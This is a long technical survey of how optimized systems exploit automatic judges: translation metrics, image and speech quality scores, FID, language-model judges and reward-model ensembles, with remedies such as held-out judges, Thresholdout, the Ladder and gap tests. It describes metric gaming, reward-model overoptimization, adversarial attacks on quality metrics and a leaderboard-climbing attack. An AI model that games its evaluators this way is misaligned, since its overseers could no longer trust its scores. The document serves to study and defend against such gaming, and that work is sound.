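| Translations chosen by | COMET (Chinese) | BLEURT (Chinese) | chrF (Chinese) | COMET (German) | BLEURT (German) | chrF (German) |
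|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No metric | 87.22 | 72.89 | 43.23 | 84.90 | 71.87 | 68.19 |
| COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 39.75 | 86.21 | 72.86 | 66.94 |
| BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 38.91 | 85.20 | 74.26 | 66.44 |

Choosing translations by COMET or BLEURT raised the metric used and lowered chrF. It also raised the other neural metric for translations into German and for both directions into English, but slightly lowered that metric's average for translations into Chinese. The two-judge model would predict a rise there too, because COMET and BLEURT have a rank correlation of about 0.75 on translations into Chinese. Evidently, a correlation measured on ordinary translations doesn't always hold for translations selected by a metric.

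The effect is larger in individual sentences than in the averages. When the researchers replaced the translation model with one ten times its size, COMET and chrF moved in the same direction for more than 70% of sentences. When they instead chose translations by COMET, COMET rose while chrF fell for about a third of sentences, and where chrF didn't change, COMET still rose by almost 2 points on average. Choosing by BLEURT distorted COMET in a similar but weaker way. Pombal and colleagues report the same pattern for other pairs of metrics.

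A good translation that uses different words from the reference scores badly on chrF, so disagreement with chrF doesn't prove that a metric is wrong. The researchers therefore also compared COMET with human ratings from WMT24, a 2024 translation competition, and found the same distortion in a system that had chosen its outputs by COMET. This comparison doesn't cover outputs chosen by BLEURT, so there is less evidence that a related metric diverges from human ratings as well as from chrF.

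The system that used COMET, Tower-v2, ranked first in all 11 of the competition's language pairs on automatic metrics, but not in the human ratings. The organizers had built their automatic ranking from CometKiwi and MetricX, so two metrics that hadn't been used to choose the final translations still overrated them.

Using a different metric didn't help much. Pombal and colleagues measured how well each metric agreed with people on pairs of systems that included Tower-v2, with credit for estimating how clear the difference was. COMET scored 0.828, compared with 0.820 for xCOMET and 0.822 for both MetricX and CometKiwi. chrF, which uses no neural network, scored only 0.596. It probably shares fewer of COMET's flaws, but it is too inaccurate for that to help. The researchers propose a correction called MintAdjust, which uses several metrics at once.

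Language models used as judges behaved similarly. From Chinese to English, choosing translations by the judge Prometheus 2 raised its score from 3.54 to 4.06 and lowered COMET from 81.58 to 80.78. InstructScore, another language-model judge, improved slightly, from −6.07 to −5.99. Choosing by InstructScore likewise raised Prometheus 2 to 3.66 and lowered COMET to 81.00. Checking either judge's choices with the other would have suggested a small gain, while COMET and chrF showed a loss. No human ratings establish which pair was right.

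Related judges can also agree because the output has improved. In *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*, Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025) used CometKiwi to choose among up to 1,024 candidate translations. For English to Japanese, scores on other neural metrics rose. Ratings from four bilingual annotators also rose, from 46 to 62 for the smallest translation model and from 69 to 75 for the largest. The sample was only 50 passages per model, but the gain appeared at all five model sizes.

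In English-to-Icelandic translation, the same neural metrics rose just as steadily, but BLEU and a variant of chrF fell for all except the largest model. Tan and colleagues found that many of the chosen translations lapsed into unrelated languages such as Chinese. Nobody rated the Icelandic output, but text in the wrong language is plainly a bad translation. The correlation $r$ for the same two judges can therefore change with the target language. These metrics track quality together in Japanese but miss the same failures in Icelandic, for which much less training text exists.

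### Why attacks often don't carry over

The results of adversarial attacks seem to contradict those from translation. When the winning Real-TSE team attacked the newer DNSMOS score, the score from the original DNSMOS network, from the same group of researchers, didn't change. *IOI* (2024) tested eight attacks on no-reference image metrics and found that images altered to fool one of PaQ-2-PiQ, HyperIQA and TReS had little effect on the scores from the other two. It attributes this to the metrics' different architectures.

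One explanation is that a gradient attack exploits the quirks of a single network, while selection exploits errors that related judges share. The mathematics of the one-step attack makes this plausible. If the attacked judge has gradient $g$ and the second judge has gradient $g'$, the attack changes the second judge's score by about

$$\varepsilon\sum_i g'_i\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)$$

If the signs of the two judges' gradients are unrelated, the effects of the pixel changes on the second judge's score mostly cancel, and that score hardly moves. This can happen even if the judges agree on every ordinary picture, because that agreement is weak evidence of how each network responds to tiny coordinated pixel changes. Selection, by contrast, picks only ordinary outputs, where errors common to both judges do matter.

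A larger transfer experiment shows that this explanation is too simple. In *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, Ghildyal and Liu (2023) used pairs of images in which people had unanimously chosen one as closer to an original. They altered the chosen image so that LPIPS, running on the network AlexNet, would rank it as further from the original than the other image. They counted how often this alteration also reversed the rankings of other metrics that had previously matched people's choice.

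| Metric | Relation to the attacked judge | Reversed after 10 steps | Reversed after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPIPS on VGG | Same method and ratings, different network | 19% | 35% |
| LPIPS on SqueezeNet | Same method and ratings, different network | 12% | 26% |
| ST-LPIPS on AlexNet | Same network, redesigned to tolerate small shifts | 4% | 8% |
| DISTS | Different learned metric | 13% | 24% |
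| PIM-5 | Learned from video frames without human ratings | 31% | 34% |
| Pixel error | No network | 5% | 8% |

The attack also worked on many judges it was not optimized against, and doubling its number of steps roughly doubled its effect on most of them. A judge that resists a weak attack on a similar judge may therefore fail under a stronger one. Similarity to the attacked judge was a poor predictor of which others would fail. PIM-5 shares no ratings with LPIPS but was among the most affected, while the redesigned metric built on the same AlexNet network as LPIPS was as resistant as plain pixel error.

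These rates probably overstate how often attacks transfer in general, because Ghildyal and Liu used 2,726 images on which a different attack had already fooled LPIPS. Their attack also lowers a judge's rating of a good image, whereas a developer chasing a high score wants to raise the rating.

An attacker can also design an attack to transfer to other judges. *SEGA* computes its perturbation from several source judges at once, which favours changes that affect all of them. In one comparison, it moved the scores of judges it had no access to by an average of 14.1 points, while a competing attack moved them by 7.3.

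Gradient-based training can also exploit errors that judges share. When Wang, Li and colleagues trained a generator on HPSv2, it got worse at following prompts, yet its scores on three other judges rose. The use of gradients seems to matter less than how far the search can move from ordinary outputs and whether it has to find a flaw that works on many inputs or judges.

### Shared features

*The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2022) provides a useful test of this because its method uses gradients to select images without changing them. The researchers generated 250,000 images, gave each one a weight, and adjusted the weights by gradient descent to lower FID. They then drew 50,000 images with probabilities given by the weights.

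They repeated this on five collections and measured the Fréchet distance with three other networks. The table shows how far each distance fell.

| Features | What the network learned from | Faces | All five collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (FID) | ImageNet classes | 66% | 42% to 72% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet classes | 37% | 17% to 42% |
| SwAV | Images without class labels | 13% | 6% to 17% |
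| CLIP | Images with captions | 4% | 4% to 11% |

FID had fallen by two thirds, but the researchers saw no clear improvement in the pictures. More than half of the false gain also appeared when measured with ResNet-50, which has a different architecture from Inception but learned the same classes. Much less of it appeared with the two networks that never learned those classes. Gao, Zhou and colleagues describe a similar gap between training networks and held-out ones when the distance itself is the training loss.

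The face images show that the Inception and ResNet-50 distances are both sensitive to ImageNet classes. ImageNet has no class for people or faces, so Inception responds to other things in the picture, such as seat belts, bow ties and academic caps. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues selected generated faces only so that each class was Inception's top prediction about as often as in real photographs. This lowered FID, which uses Inception, by 11% and the ResNet-50 distance by 8.5%, but the SwAV and CLIP distances fell by less than 1%.

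In another of their comparisons, the CLIP distance fell by about 40% when the images did look better, which suggests that CLIP isn't simply less sensitive to improvements.

A generator can pick up these features without anyone optimizing FID. Projected FastGAN was trained against a network pretrained on ImageNet classes. Its FID on faces is about the same as that of StyleGAN2, another generator, but its faces are visibly more distorted, and people in an earlier study preferred StyleGAN2's. The CLIP distance also ranks StyleGAN2 clearly ahead.

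*Revisiting Diffusion Models* (2025) uses CLIP to check for the same problem in a one-step generator. On ImageNet, the new generator improved on a strong rival by both measures, with FID falling from 1.52 to 1.13 and the CLIP distance from 0.75 to 0.51. On faces, FID fell from 1.55 to 0.83 while the CLIP distance stayed at about 0.8. The paper concludes that leaked information doesn't explain its results. The ImageNet figures support this, but the CLIP distance doesn't confirm the large gain on faces.

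Many newer generators have a similar connection to DINOv2. Representation alignment (REPA) speeds up training by making a generator's internal activations resemble DINOv2's features for the same part of the image (*From Plato to Aristotle*, 2026). In *PixelDiT* (2025), REPA lowered FID from 6.58 to 2.36 after 80 passes through the training data, and from 4.33 to 1.97 after 160.

Those gains were measured with FID, which uses Inception features, so they don't depend on DINOv2 as a judge. A Fréchet distance in DINOv2 features would be a related judge for a generator aligned with DINOv2, even if nobody had trained on that distance. FID alone can't show how much alignment inflates a DINOv2 score. *REPA-G* (2026) compares images from DINOv2-aligned generators in the feature spaces of DINOv2, CLIP, MAE and two other networks, so a reader can see whether a gain is specific to DINOv2.

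Networks with no direct connection can still miss the same flaws. *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* (2026) argues that networks trained to recognise content learn to ignore texture, sharpness and local coherence, which people notice. The CLIP and DINO versions of FID also average features over the whole image, as the Inception version does. So although a CLIP distance can expose a gain that comes only from matching ImageNet classes, it may miss a flaw in fine texture that Inception also misses.

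### Shared model families

Developers increasingly use general language models as judges, often choosing one from a different company to avoid bias. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models from different companies make different mistakes, using the answers 71 models gave to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random.

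In a larger set of 349 models, sharing a developer raised this agreement by about 7 percentage points and sharing a base architecture by about 8. More accurate models also agreed more on their wrong answers, even when they had different developers and architectures. One pair, from Google and Writer, chose the same wrong answer more than 99.8% of the time, although neither company had announced any connection between them. A developer can't always tell from public information whether two judges are related.

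Kim and colleagues then used single models to mark the others' answers. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. Judges often overstated accuracy more for models from their own company.

Two later studies measured $r$ directly for judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, each with 100 human answers. The correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.39 and ranged from 0.16 to 0.60 across pairs. The difficulty of the questions, measured by how much people disagreed on each one, explained only a small part of this correlation.

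Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared more recent judges on 400 pairs of answers with known preferences.

| Judges | Average accuracy | Average correlation of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 |

Choosing a judge from another company gave no protection here. Among the six stronger models, pairs from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, and pairs of Gemini models averaged 0.40. Pairing a strong model with a small open-weight one lowered the correlation to 0.07.

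Two accurate judges can have highly correlated errors and still rarely be wrong together. Two judges that are each 92% accurate, with an error correlation of 0.56, are both wrong on about 5% of pairs. Two of the small models are both wrong on about 16%, despite their lower correlation. But a system optimized against one strong judge will tend to find the few cases where that judge fails, and another strong judge will often fail there too.

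The cause of these shared errors is uncertain. Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned three small models with reinforcement learning, and the correlation between their errors fell slightly, so this kind of training alone doesn't explain the correlation. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of judge built for making decisions. It lists several possible causes, including shared training data, an overly literal reading of the instructions, and disagreement among the human raters, which would mean that some of the "shared errors" are noise in the ratings.

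A judge can also be related to the system it evaluates through that system's training data. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained copies of a small language model on 30,000 answers written by GPT-4o or by Gemini, then had judges compare the copies. For each copy, they calculated how far the win rate from its related judge exceeded the average of the two judges' win rates, as a percentage of that average. If the related judge gives a copy a 60% win rate and the other gives it 40%, the average is 50% and the excess is 10 points, or 20% of the average.

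| Relation between the judge and the source of the training data | Average excess |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Source had itself learned from the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Different model in the same series | 8.9% |
| Different series from the same company | 2.8% |

Nobody had optimized these copies for a judge's score, so imitation was enough to produce the bias, though copies trained on GPT-4o and Llama answers showed almost none. The excess measures disagreement between judges rather than error. But in a separate test with human labels, GPT-4's mistakes favoured models trained on its own answers by 17.8 percentage points.

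Style seems to explain much of the effect. The judges couldn't reliably recognise the copies trained on their answers, but a simple text classifier could tell the copies apart 82% of the time. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove their distinctive style, the excess for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. All this evidence on model families comes from text, and the correlations may differ for judges of images or speech.

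### Estimating the correlation from human ratings

With some human ratings, a developer can estimate $r$ instead of guessing it from how the judges were built. Kim and colleagues did this for 20 models that rated how well résumés fit job descriptions. They subtracted the human rating from each model's rating and correlated the differences.

This simple method overestimates $r$ if the ratings are noisy. Let the human rating be $H=Q+N$, where $N$ is independent noise. Subtracting $H$ from both judges' scores puts the same noise into both differences, and their correlation becomes

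$$\frac{r\,\mathrm{var}(E)+\mathrm{var}(N)}{\mathrm{var}(E)+\mathrm{var}(N)}$$

If the noise in the labels varies as much as the judges' errors, two judges with independent errors appear to have errors correlated at 0.5. Noise on that scale is realistic for speech, where two rating runs on the same DNSMOS clips correlated at only about 0.5. The effect is smaller when the labels are reliable. When Hossain and colleagues randomly reversed between 1% and 10% of their labels, the estimated correlation for their main group of ten judges stayed between 0.208 and 0.226.

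Splitting the raters into two random groups removes the problem. With average ratings $H_a$ and $H_b$ from the two groups:

1. Put each judge on the raters' scale by multiplying its scores by $\mathrm{cov}(H_a,H_b)/\mathrm{cov}(S,H_a)$, so that one more point of quality adds one point to the score on average.
2. Subtract a different group's rating from each judge's score, so that the two differences no longer share any rater's noise.
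3. Calculate

$$\hat r=\frac{\mathrm{cov}(S_1-H_a,\;S_2-H_b)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{cov}(S_1-H_a,\;S_1-H_b)\,\mathrm{cov}(S_2-H_a,\;S_2-H_b)}}$$

The numerator estimates the covariance of the judges' errors, and the two terms under the root estimate the variance of each judge's error. The estimated correlation can be imprecise, especially for accurate judges, because they make few errors to compare. Even with 400 reliably labelled pairs, Hossain and colleagues' 95% interval for the three most accurate judges ran from 0.42 to 0.68.

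An estimate from ordinary outputs can also miss errors that appear only after optimization, as with the Icelandic translations. A developer can instead collect ratings for outputs that the target judge selected and measure how much each judge overstates their quality, after subtracting any average gap between that judge's scores and the ratings on ordinary outputs. If the target judge overstates quality by 1.77 points on average and the second judge by 0.89, the second judge has repeated half of the target judge's error, so $r$ is 0.5 in the two-judge model. Rater noise mostly averages out of this comparison, and the ratings come from the outputs that the second judge is supposed to check.

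## How should a judge be kept out of training?

A gain on a held-out judge is convincing only if nobody used that judge to train, filter, tune or select the system. Leaving it out of the loss isn't enough, because it can still influence the system through filtering, tuning or selection. Even a judge kept out of all these steps may share the target judge's errors.

### Degrees of separation

Developers can separate a held-out judge from the target judge in several ways, and can combine them:

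- Different weights: the judge is another network of the same kind, such as a smaller version of the target judge.
- Different training data: the judge learned from other ratings, or from a different task.
- A different principle of measurement: instead of predicting a rating, the judge might count the words that a speech recogniser gets wrong.
- A secret identity: competition organisers don't name the judge until entries have closed.
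- Limited access: developers know the judge but can get only a few scores from it, and no gradients.

Changing the weights, data or principle can reduce the errors the two judges share. Secrecy and limited access make it harder to find new errors in the held-out judge, but they don't reduce the shared ones, so a system that exploits a shared error will still score too high on a secret judge.

The 2025 competition at WMT, a yearly conference on machine translation, shows how weak the first kind of separation can be. The developers of one entry, Shy-hunyuan-MT, trained it with reinforcement learning on two rewards, xCOMET-XXL and GEMBA. GEMBA is a prompt for rating translations with a language model, in this case DeepSeek V3. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) ranked the entries for most languages by averaging five scores: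 the smaller xCOMET-XL, two other trained metrics, and GEMBA on two other language models.

Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in automatic scoring in 15 of the 16 language pairs that people also rated. In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) report that human ratings put it statistically level with the top entry in only two pairs, and they suggest its training rewards may be the reason. The table compares it with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best system overall by human rating, on translations from English. Higher is better in every row.

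| Judge | Shy (Czech) | Gemini (Czech) | Shy (Egyptian Arabic) | Gemini (Egyptian Arabic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xCOMET-XL | 0.639 | 0.574 | 0.388 | 0.267 |
| CometKiwi-XL | 0.658 | 0.633 | 0.658 | 0.552 |
| MetricX | −5.5 | −6.2 | −5.7 | −7.6 |
| GEMBA on Command A | 83.7 | 83.8 | 76.3 | 79.5 |
| GEMBA on GPT-4.1 | 89.4 | 91.5 | 75.0 | 84.5 |
| People | 87.1 | 88.7 | 3.2 | 60.6 |

All three trained metrics preferred Shy-hunyuan-MT to Gemini in both languages, including the two that were not used in its reward. Both GEMBA judges preferred Gemini, as people did, although Command A's scores for Czech barely differed. In this comparison, changing the language model behind the same prompt gave more separation than using a smaller version of the same trained metric. But the GEMBA judges still made mistakes. For Czech, both scored GPT-4.1's translations slightly above Shy-hunyuan-MT's, while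 people gave GPT-4.1 80.8 and Shy-hunyuan-MT 87.1.

The collapse in Egyptian Arabic probably has little to do with training on metrics. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues note that systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic instead of the dialect, and several entries with much worse automatic ranks also got human scores below 5.

### How a held-out judge leaks back in

A judge that starts a project fully separate from training can lose that separation when its scores are used for routine decisions, most commonly choosing a checkpoint. Suppose a team saves 20 checkpoints of equal quality and picks the one the held-out judge scores highest. If the judge's average score for each checkpoint has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05, the largest of the 20 errors is on average 1.87 standard deviations above zero, so the chosen checkpoint will look about 0.09 better than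 it is. Tuning hyperparameters, such as the learning rate or the loss weights, has the same effect over more candidates, and each result also guides the next attempt.

A judge can also influence training through the data. The WMT organisers published a list of recommended training texts, most of them with scores from CometKiwi-22, and then used the related CometKiwi-XL in the automatic ranking. A team that dropped the low-scoring texts was tuning its system to a metric related to one of the ranking judges, perhaps without realising it.

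Leaderboards let many teams tune their entries to the same metrics at once. *The First Challenge on Mobile Real-World Image Super-Resolution at NTIRE 2026* (2026) describes a competition to enlarge photographs on a phone. A server sends teams their scores on the ranking metrics so that they can refine their entries. NTIRE holds image restoration competitions every year, and another of its 2026 competitions, on removing reflections from photographs, drew about 1,000 submissions.

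A judge enters training most slowly when researchers publish it and others then adopt it as a loss or reward. WMT's organisers expected the judge GEMBA to reduce the bias toward systems that use a metric to choose among candidate translations, but Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues found that some entrants had already trained on GEMBA.

### Reusing a test set

Repeated scoring also leads to overfitting, because a team that keeps every change that raises its score on the same 500 clips partly fits the peculiarities of those clips. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this effect in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random yes-or-no label. They kept attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, and let 500 of them vote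 on the label. Because the labels were random, the true accuracy of any such vote is 50%, but the measured accuracy on the held-out set was over 63%.

A short calculation gives the same figure. By luck alone, the chosen attributes correlate with the labels in the held-out set at about 0.015 on average. One such attribute predicts those labels barely better than guessing, but a combined vote of 500 gets about 63% of them right.

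Their remedy, called Thresholdout, restricts what the developer learns from the held-out examples. For a learned judge, let each example's score be the judge's rating of the system's output, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Each time the developer asks about a system, the procedure is:

1. Calculate the average score on the training examples and on the held-out examples.
2. If the two averages differ by less than a threshold, blurred with a little random noise, return the training average.
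3. Otherwise, return the held-out average with some noise added, and deduct one from a fixed budget.
4. Stop answering when the budget runs out.

In a hypothetical example, the threshold is 0.04 and the budget is 10. Version A of a denoiser averages 0.70 on the training examples and 0.69 on the held-out ones. The gap is below the threshold, so the developer sees the training average of 0.70. Version B averages 0.78 on the training examples and 0.70 on the held-out ones. This gap exceeds the threshold, so the developer sees a number close to 0.70 and learns that most of the gain was specific to the training examples. That leaves nine such answers in the budget.

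The number of examples the held-out set needs grows with the logarithm of the number of questions and roughly with the square root of the budget, so a small set can be enough for many questions as long as few of them reveal overfitting. Thresholdout prevented the false discovery in the experiment with random labels, but Dwork and colleagues used less noise than their proof requires, and the reported accuracy could still be off by 0.04.

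The Ladder, from Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, applies a similar idea to leaderboards. It shows a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score. With a margin of 0.01, a team might see this:

| Submission | Actual error rate | Error rate shown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.294 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.284 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.276 | 0.28 |
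| 5 | 0.268 | 0.27 |

The fourth submission did better than the third on these examples, but the team can't tell, so it can't build on a difference that may be luck.

Anyone can climb an ordinary leaderboard without a model. An attacker submits many sets of random labels, keeps those that score above 50% accuracy, and takes a majority vote among them for each label. Blum and Hardt ran this attack on a leaderboard with 4,000 labels. By a rough calculation, 1,000 submissions to a leaderboard of that size would lower the displayed error rate to about 39%, while the error rate on any other labels would stay at 50%. After $k$ submissions on $n$ examples, the error rate shown on an ordinary leaderboard can be off by an amount proportional to $\sqrt{k/n}$. The Ladder's worst-case inaccuracy grows only as $(\log k/n)^{1/3}$.

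The Ladder may have little practical benefit when nobody attacks the leaderboard. Blum and Hardt replayed 1,785 submissions from a competition on predicting photo quality, and the Ladder gave almost the same ranking as the original leaderboard because the entrants had barely overfitted. The Ladder's guarantee also weakens if a team opens several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of examples needed to keep the error below a given level grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

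### Fresh examples don't correct the judge

Let $\hat J$ be the judge's average score on the test examples, $\bar J$ its average over all examples the system might face, and $\bar Q$ the system's average quality on the same scale. The error in the reported score has two parts:

$$\hat J-\bar Q=(\hat J-\bar J)+(\bar J-\bar Q)$$

Thresholdout and the Ladder limit the error that comes from having a finite set of examples, but not the judge's own systematic error. If a denoiser has learned to add a pattern that DNSMOS overrates, it will get the same inflated score on a million new recordings.

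Hiding test data also doesn't protect against flaws in the metric. In *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Video Saliency Prediction* (2026), a competition to predict where viewers look, teams saw their scores on a public part of the test set, while a private part determined the final ranking. This protects against fitting the public videos, but any flaw in the metrics would affect both parts because they were scored the same way. Human ratings of the private examples would address both problems, but every new system would need new ratings.

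### The gap test

Developers can look for systematic error during training by plotting the scores from the target judge and a held-out judge at every checkpoint and investigating if the scores diverge. Both sets of scores first need to be converted to the raters' scale, as when estimating $r$ from human ratings.

In the two-judge model, the expected gap is $1-r$ times the target judge's overstatement. The gap is largest when the judges' errors are independent and disappears when they share all their errors, but quality rises by the same amount whatever the value of $r$. A gap therefore shows that the target score is too high, but not that training has begun to do harm. A falling held-out score is better evidence of harm. For example, JiT-B's CLIP distance got worse while its Inception distance was still improving.

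Even a fall can mislead. When Tan and colleagues increased the number of candidate translations, average BLEU and chrF++, a variant of chrF, peaked at 16 to 32 candidates and then declined slightly, although the neural metrics kept rising. For a model with 7 billion parameters translating into Chinese, the scores were:

| Candidates | BLEU | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.2 | 73.6 |
| 8 | 35.8 | 77.0 |
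| 1,024 | 35.4 | 79.1 |

A developer using BLEU for the gap test would have stopped early, even though the human ratings for Japanese were much higher with 1,024 candidates than with one. BLEU also ranked small models with 1,024 candidates below larger models with one, while the annotators often preferred the small models. For example, they gave the 7-billion-parameter model 67 points with 1,024 candidates and the 14-billion-parameter model 60 with one. But the annotators rated nothing between 1 and 1,024 candidates, so the late decline in BLEU may have been a false alarm or a correct warning of a small loss of quality.

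For Icelandic, the chosen translations lapsed into other languages, and the fall in BLEU correctly signaled this failure. A developer using a neural metric as the held-out judge would have missed it.

Random variation also causes false alarms, especially with many checkpoints. A rule from Blum and Hardt's version of the Ladder without a fixed margin could reduce them. It compares two submissions example by example and counts an improvement only if the average difference exceeds its standard error. A gap test can apply the same rule to a fall in the held-out score, with a higher threshold because it makes many comparisons.

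When the curves diverge, the safest response is to have people compare outputs from before and after that point. If a team instead stops training there, it has used the held-out judge to choose a checkpoint, so it needs another judge or human ratings for the final evaluation.

### What competitions do now

Organisers have reacted to metric tuning in very different ways. In this table, "enlarging" means increasing a photograph's resolution.

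| Competition | Use of automatic scores | Final order |
|---|---|---|
| WMT translation, 2025 | Chose about 18 systems per language pair for human rating | People for those systems, automatic scores for the rest |
| WMT translation, 2026 (rules) | No preselection and no preliminary ranking | People |
| NTIRE 2026, removing reflections | Published beside the human scores | People |
| NTIRE 2026, removing raindrops | Feedback and ranking | PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS |
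| NTIRE 2026, enlarging, perceptual track | Ranking | Seven metrics |
| NTIRE 2026, enlarging on phones | Feedback and ranking | Six metrics and speed |
| Real-TSE speech extraction, 2026 | Ranking | Automatic scores, after a change of quality judge |

WMT has moved furthest. In 2025, human ratings already decided the final results for the systems people rated, but automatic scores helped determine which systems those were, so a team could still gain a place by tuning to the scores. Under the WMT (2026) rules, every team's main entry is instead due to receive human ratings, except broken outliers and possibly, if there are too many entries, the weakest systems in the unrestricted track. To make this affordable, the organisers planned to decide during the evaluation which translations to rate next. They seem to have done so, since *Hy-MT3* (2026) lists their findings under the subtitle "Contrastive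 dynamic human evaluation at scale".

In a companion competition, WMT (2026) ranks the judges by how well their scores correlate with the new human ratings. This tests them on current systems instead of old ones. However, the reference translations come from machine translation, and in some cases an automatic procedure selects them, which could favour a metric related to that procedure.

The NTIRE challenges have no common policy on keeping judges out of training. *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Single Image Reflection Removal in the Wild* (2026) ranked its eleven teams by human scores alone, though the winner also had the best PSNR. *NTIRE 2026 The Second Challenge on Day and Night Raindrop Removal* (2026) used the same three metrics for online feedback and for the final ranking, but in separate stages of the competition.

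In the perceptual track of *The Fourth Challenge on Image Super-Resolution (×4) at NTIRE 2026* (2026), the two best entries scored 0.97 and 0.95 out of 1 on CLIP-IQA. Two of the best entries in the pixel-accuracy track scored about 0.5. The perceptual entries may well look better, but CLIP-IQA was one of the seven metrics used to rank them, so its scores can't show how much of the difference people would see. The organisers of the phone competition rerun each team's code, which catches false results but not genuine outputs that the metrics overrate.

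Klement and colleagues asked the organisers of the Real-TSE Challenge to drop both DNSMOS and speaker similarity, or to replace them with measures that no entry had attacked, deliberately or not. The organisers replaced the newer DNSMOS score with the P.808 score, which was never secret. Klement and colleagues had even reported it for their own system. The P.808 score was useful mainly because teams had no reason to raise it, and they would have a reason if the next competition announced it as a ranking metric.

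## Do ensembles and hardened judges hold up longer?

Developers can also try to make the target judge harder to exploit by combining several judges into an ensemble or by training one judge to resist attacks. An ensemble can be the target a system is optimized for, or it can evaluate a system optimized for something else. If it was the target, its score for that system needs the same outside check as a single target judge's score.

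### How much error averaging removes

Suppose $k$ judges score an output of quality $Q$ as $S_i=Q+E_i$. The errors have mean zero and the same variance, and any two of them have a correlation of $r$. The variance of their sum contains $k$ variances and $k(k-1)$ covariances of size $r\,\mathrm{var}(E)$. Dividing by $k^2$ gives the error variance of the average score:

$$\mathrm{var}(\bar E)=\mathrm{var}(E)\,\frac{1+(k-1)r}{k}$$

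If the errors are independent, the error variance shrinks to zero as the number of judges grows. If $r$ is 0.5, no number of judges can remove more than half of it. The table applies the formula to the earlier best-of-100 example, in which quality and each judge's error have a variance of 1.

| Judges | $r$ | Error variance | Quality of the winner | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | | 1.00 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
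| 5 | 0 | 0.20 | 2.29 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 1.98 | 1.19 |
| Unlimited | 0.5 | 0.50 | 2.05 | 1.02 |

Averaging five related judges gives most of the error reduction that averaging any number of them could. The nine language-model judges that Kohli tested had an average error correlation of 0.39. At that correlation, averaging all nine would reduce the error about as much as averaging two independent judges.

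### Mean, minimum or a penalty for disagreement

The mean isn't the only way to combine scores. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared it with two more cautious rules. One uses the lowest score that any member gives. The other subtracts a penalty for disagreement from the mean:

$$R=\bar S-\lambda\,\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k(S_i-\bar S)^2$$

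In this invented example, five judges score three outputs, and $\lambda$ is 0.5:

| Output | Quality | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean less penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 2.8, 2.9, 3.0, 3.1, 3.2 | 3.00 | 2.8 | 2.99 |
| B | 2.5 | 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 6.0 | 3.20 | 2.5 | 2.22 |
| C | 2.0 | 4.0, 4.0, 4.0, 4.0, 4.0 | 4.00 | 4.0 | 4.00 |

One judge overrates B so badly that the mean ranks it above A. The cautious rules rank A above B. All three rules choose C, the worst output, because every judge makes the same mistake about it.

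Taking the lowest score in an ensemble is cautious, but it can reject a good output because one judge underrates it. It also requires scores with a common zero point, which preference votes don't provide, so the lowest score may simply come from a model that gives every answer a low score. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) fixed this by adding a small term to the training loss that pulls the two scores in each pair toward a sum of zero.

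### Experiments with reward models

Coste and colleagues used the gold-model setup from Gao, Schulman and Hilton, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and five smaller reward models that differed only in their random seeds. They reversed a random quarter of the preference labels to imitate disagreement among people.

When an ensemble chose the best of up to 12,500 answers, the gold score eventually fell if the ensemble used the plain mean of its members' scores, but not if it used the minimum or the penalized mean. Ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 75% over the average single judge, or 30% when no labels were reversed. Most of the benefit came from the first four members.

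Overoptimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. The cautious rules reduced it but stopped it only when combined with a small KL penalty (weight 0.01). A single judge needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold score. During training, the variance among the five judges' scores grew about 2.5-fold under the plain mean, compared with 20% under the penalized mean. This suggests that the plain mean let the language model drift toward answers that only some of the judges overrated.

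The setup favoured ensembles, because random label errors don't teach judges a consistent bias. Human raters may have one, and every judge trained on their ratings would then learn it.

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data for two of their three tasks. They pretrained five language models with different random seeds and fine-tuned each five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. They could then compare ensembles whose members came from one pretraining run with ensembles whose members came from five.

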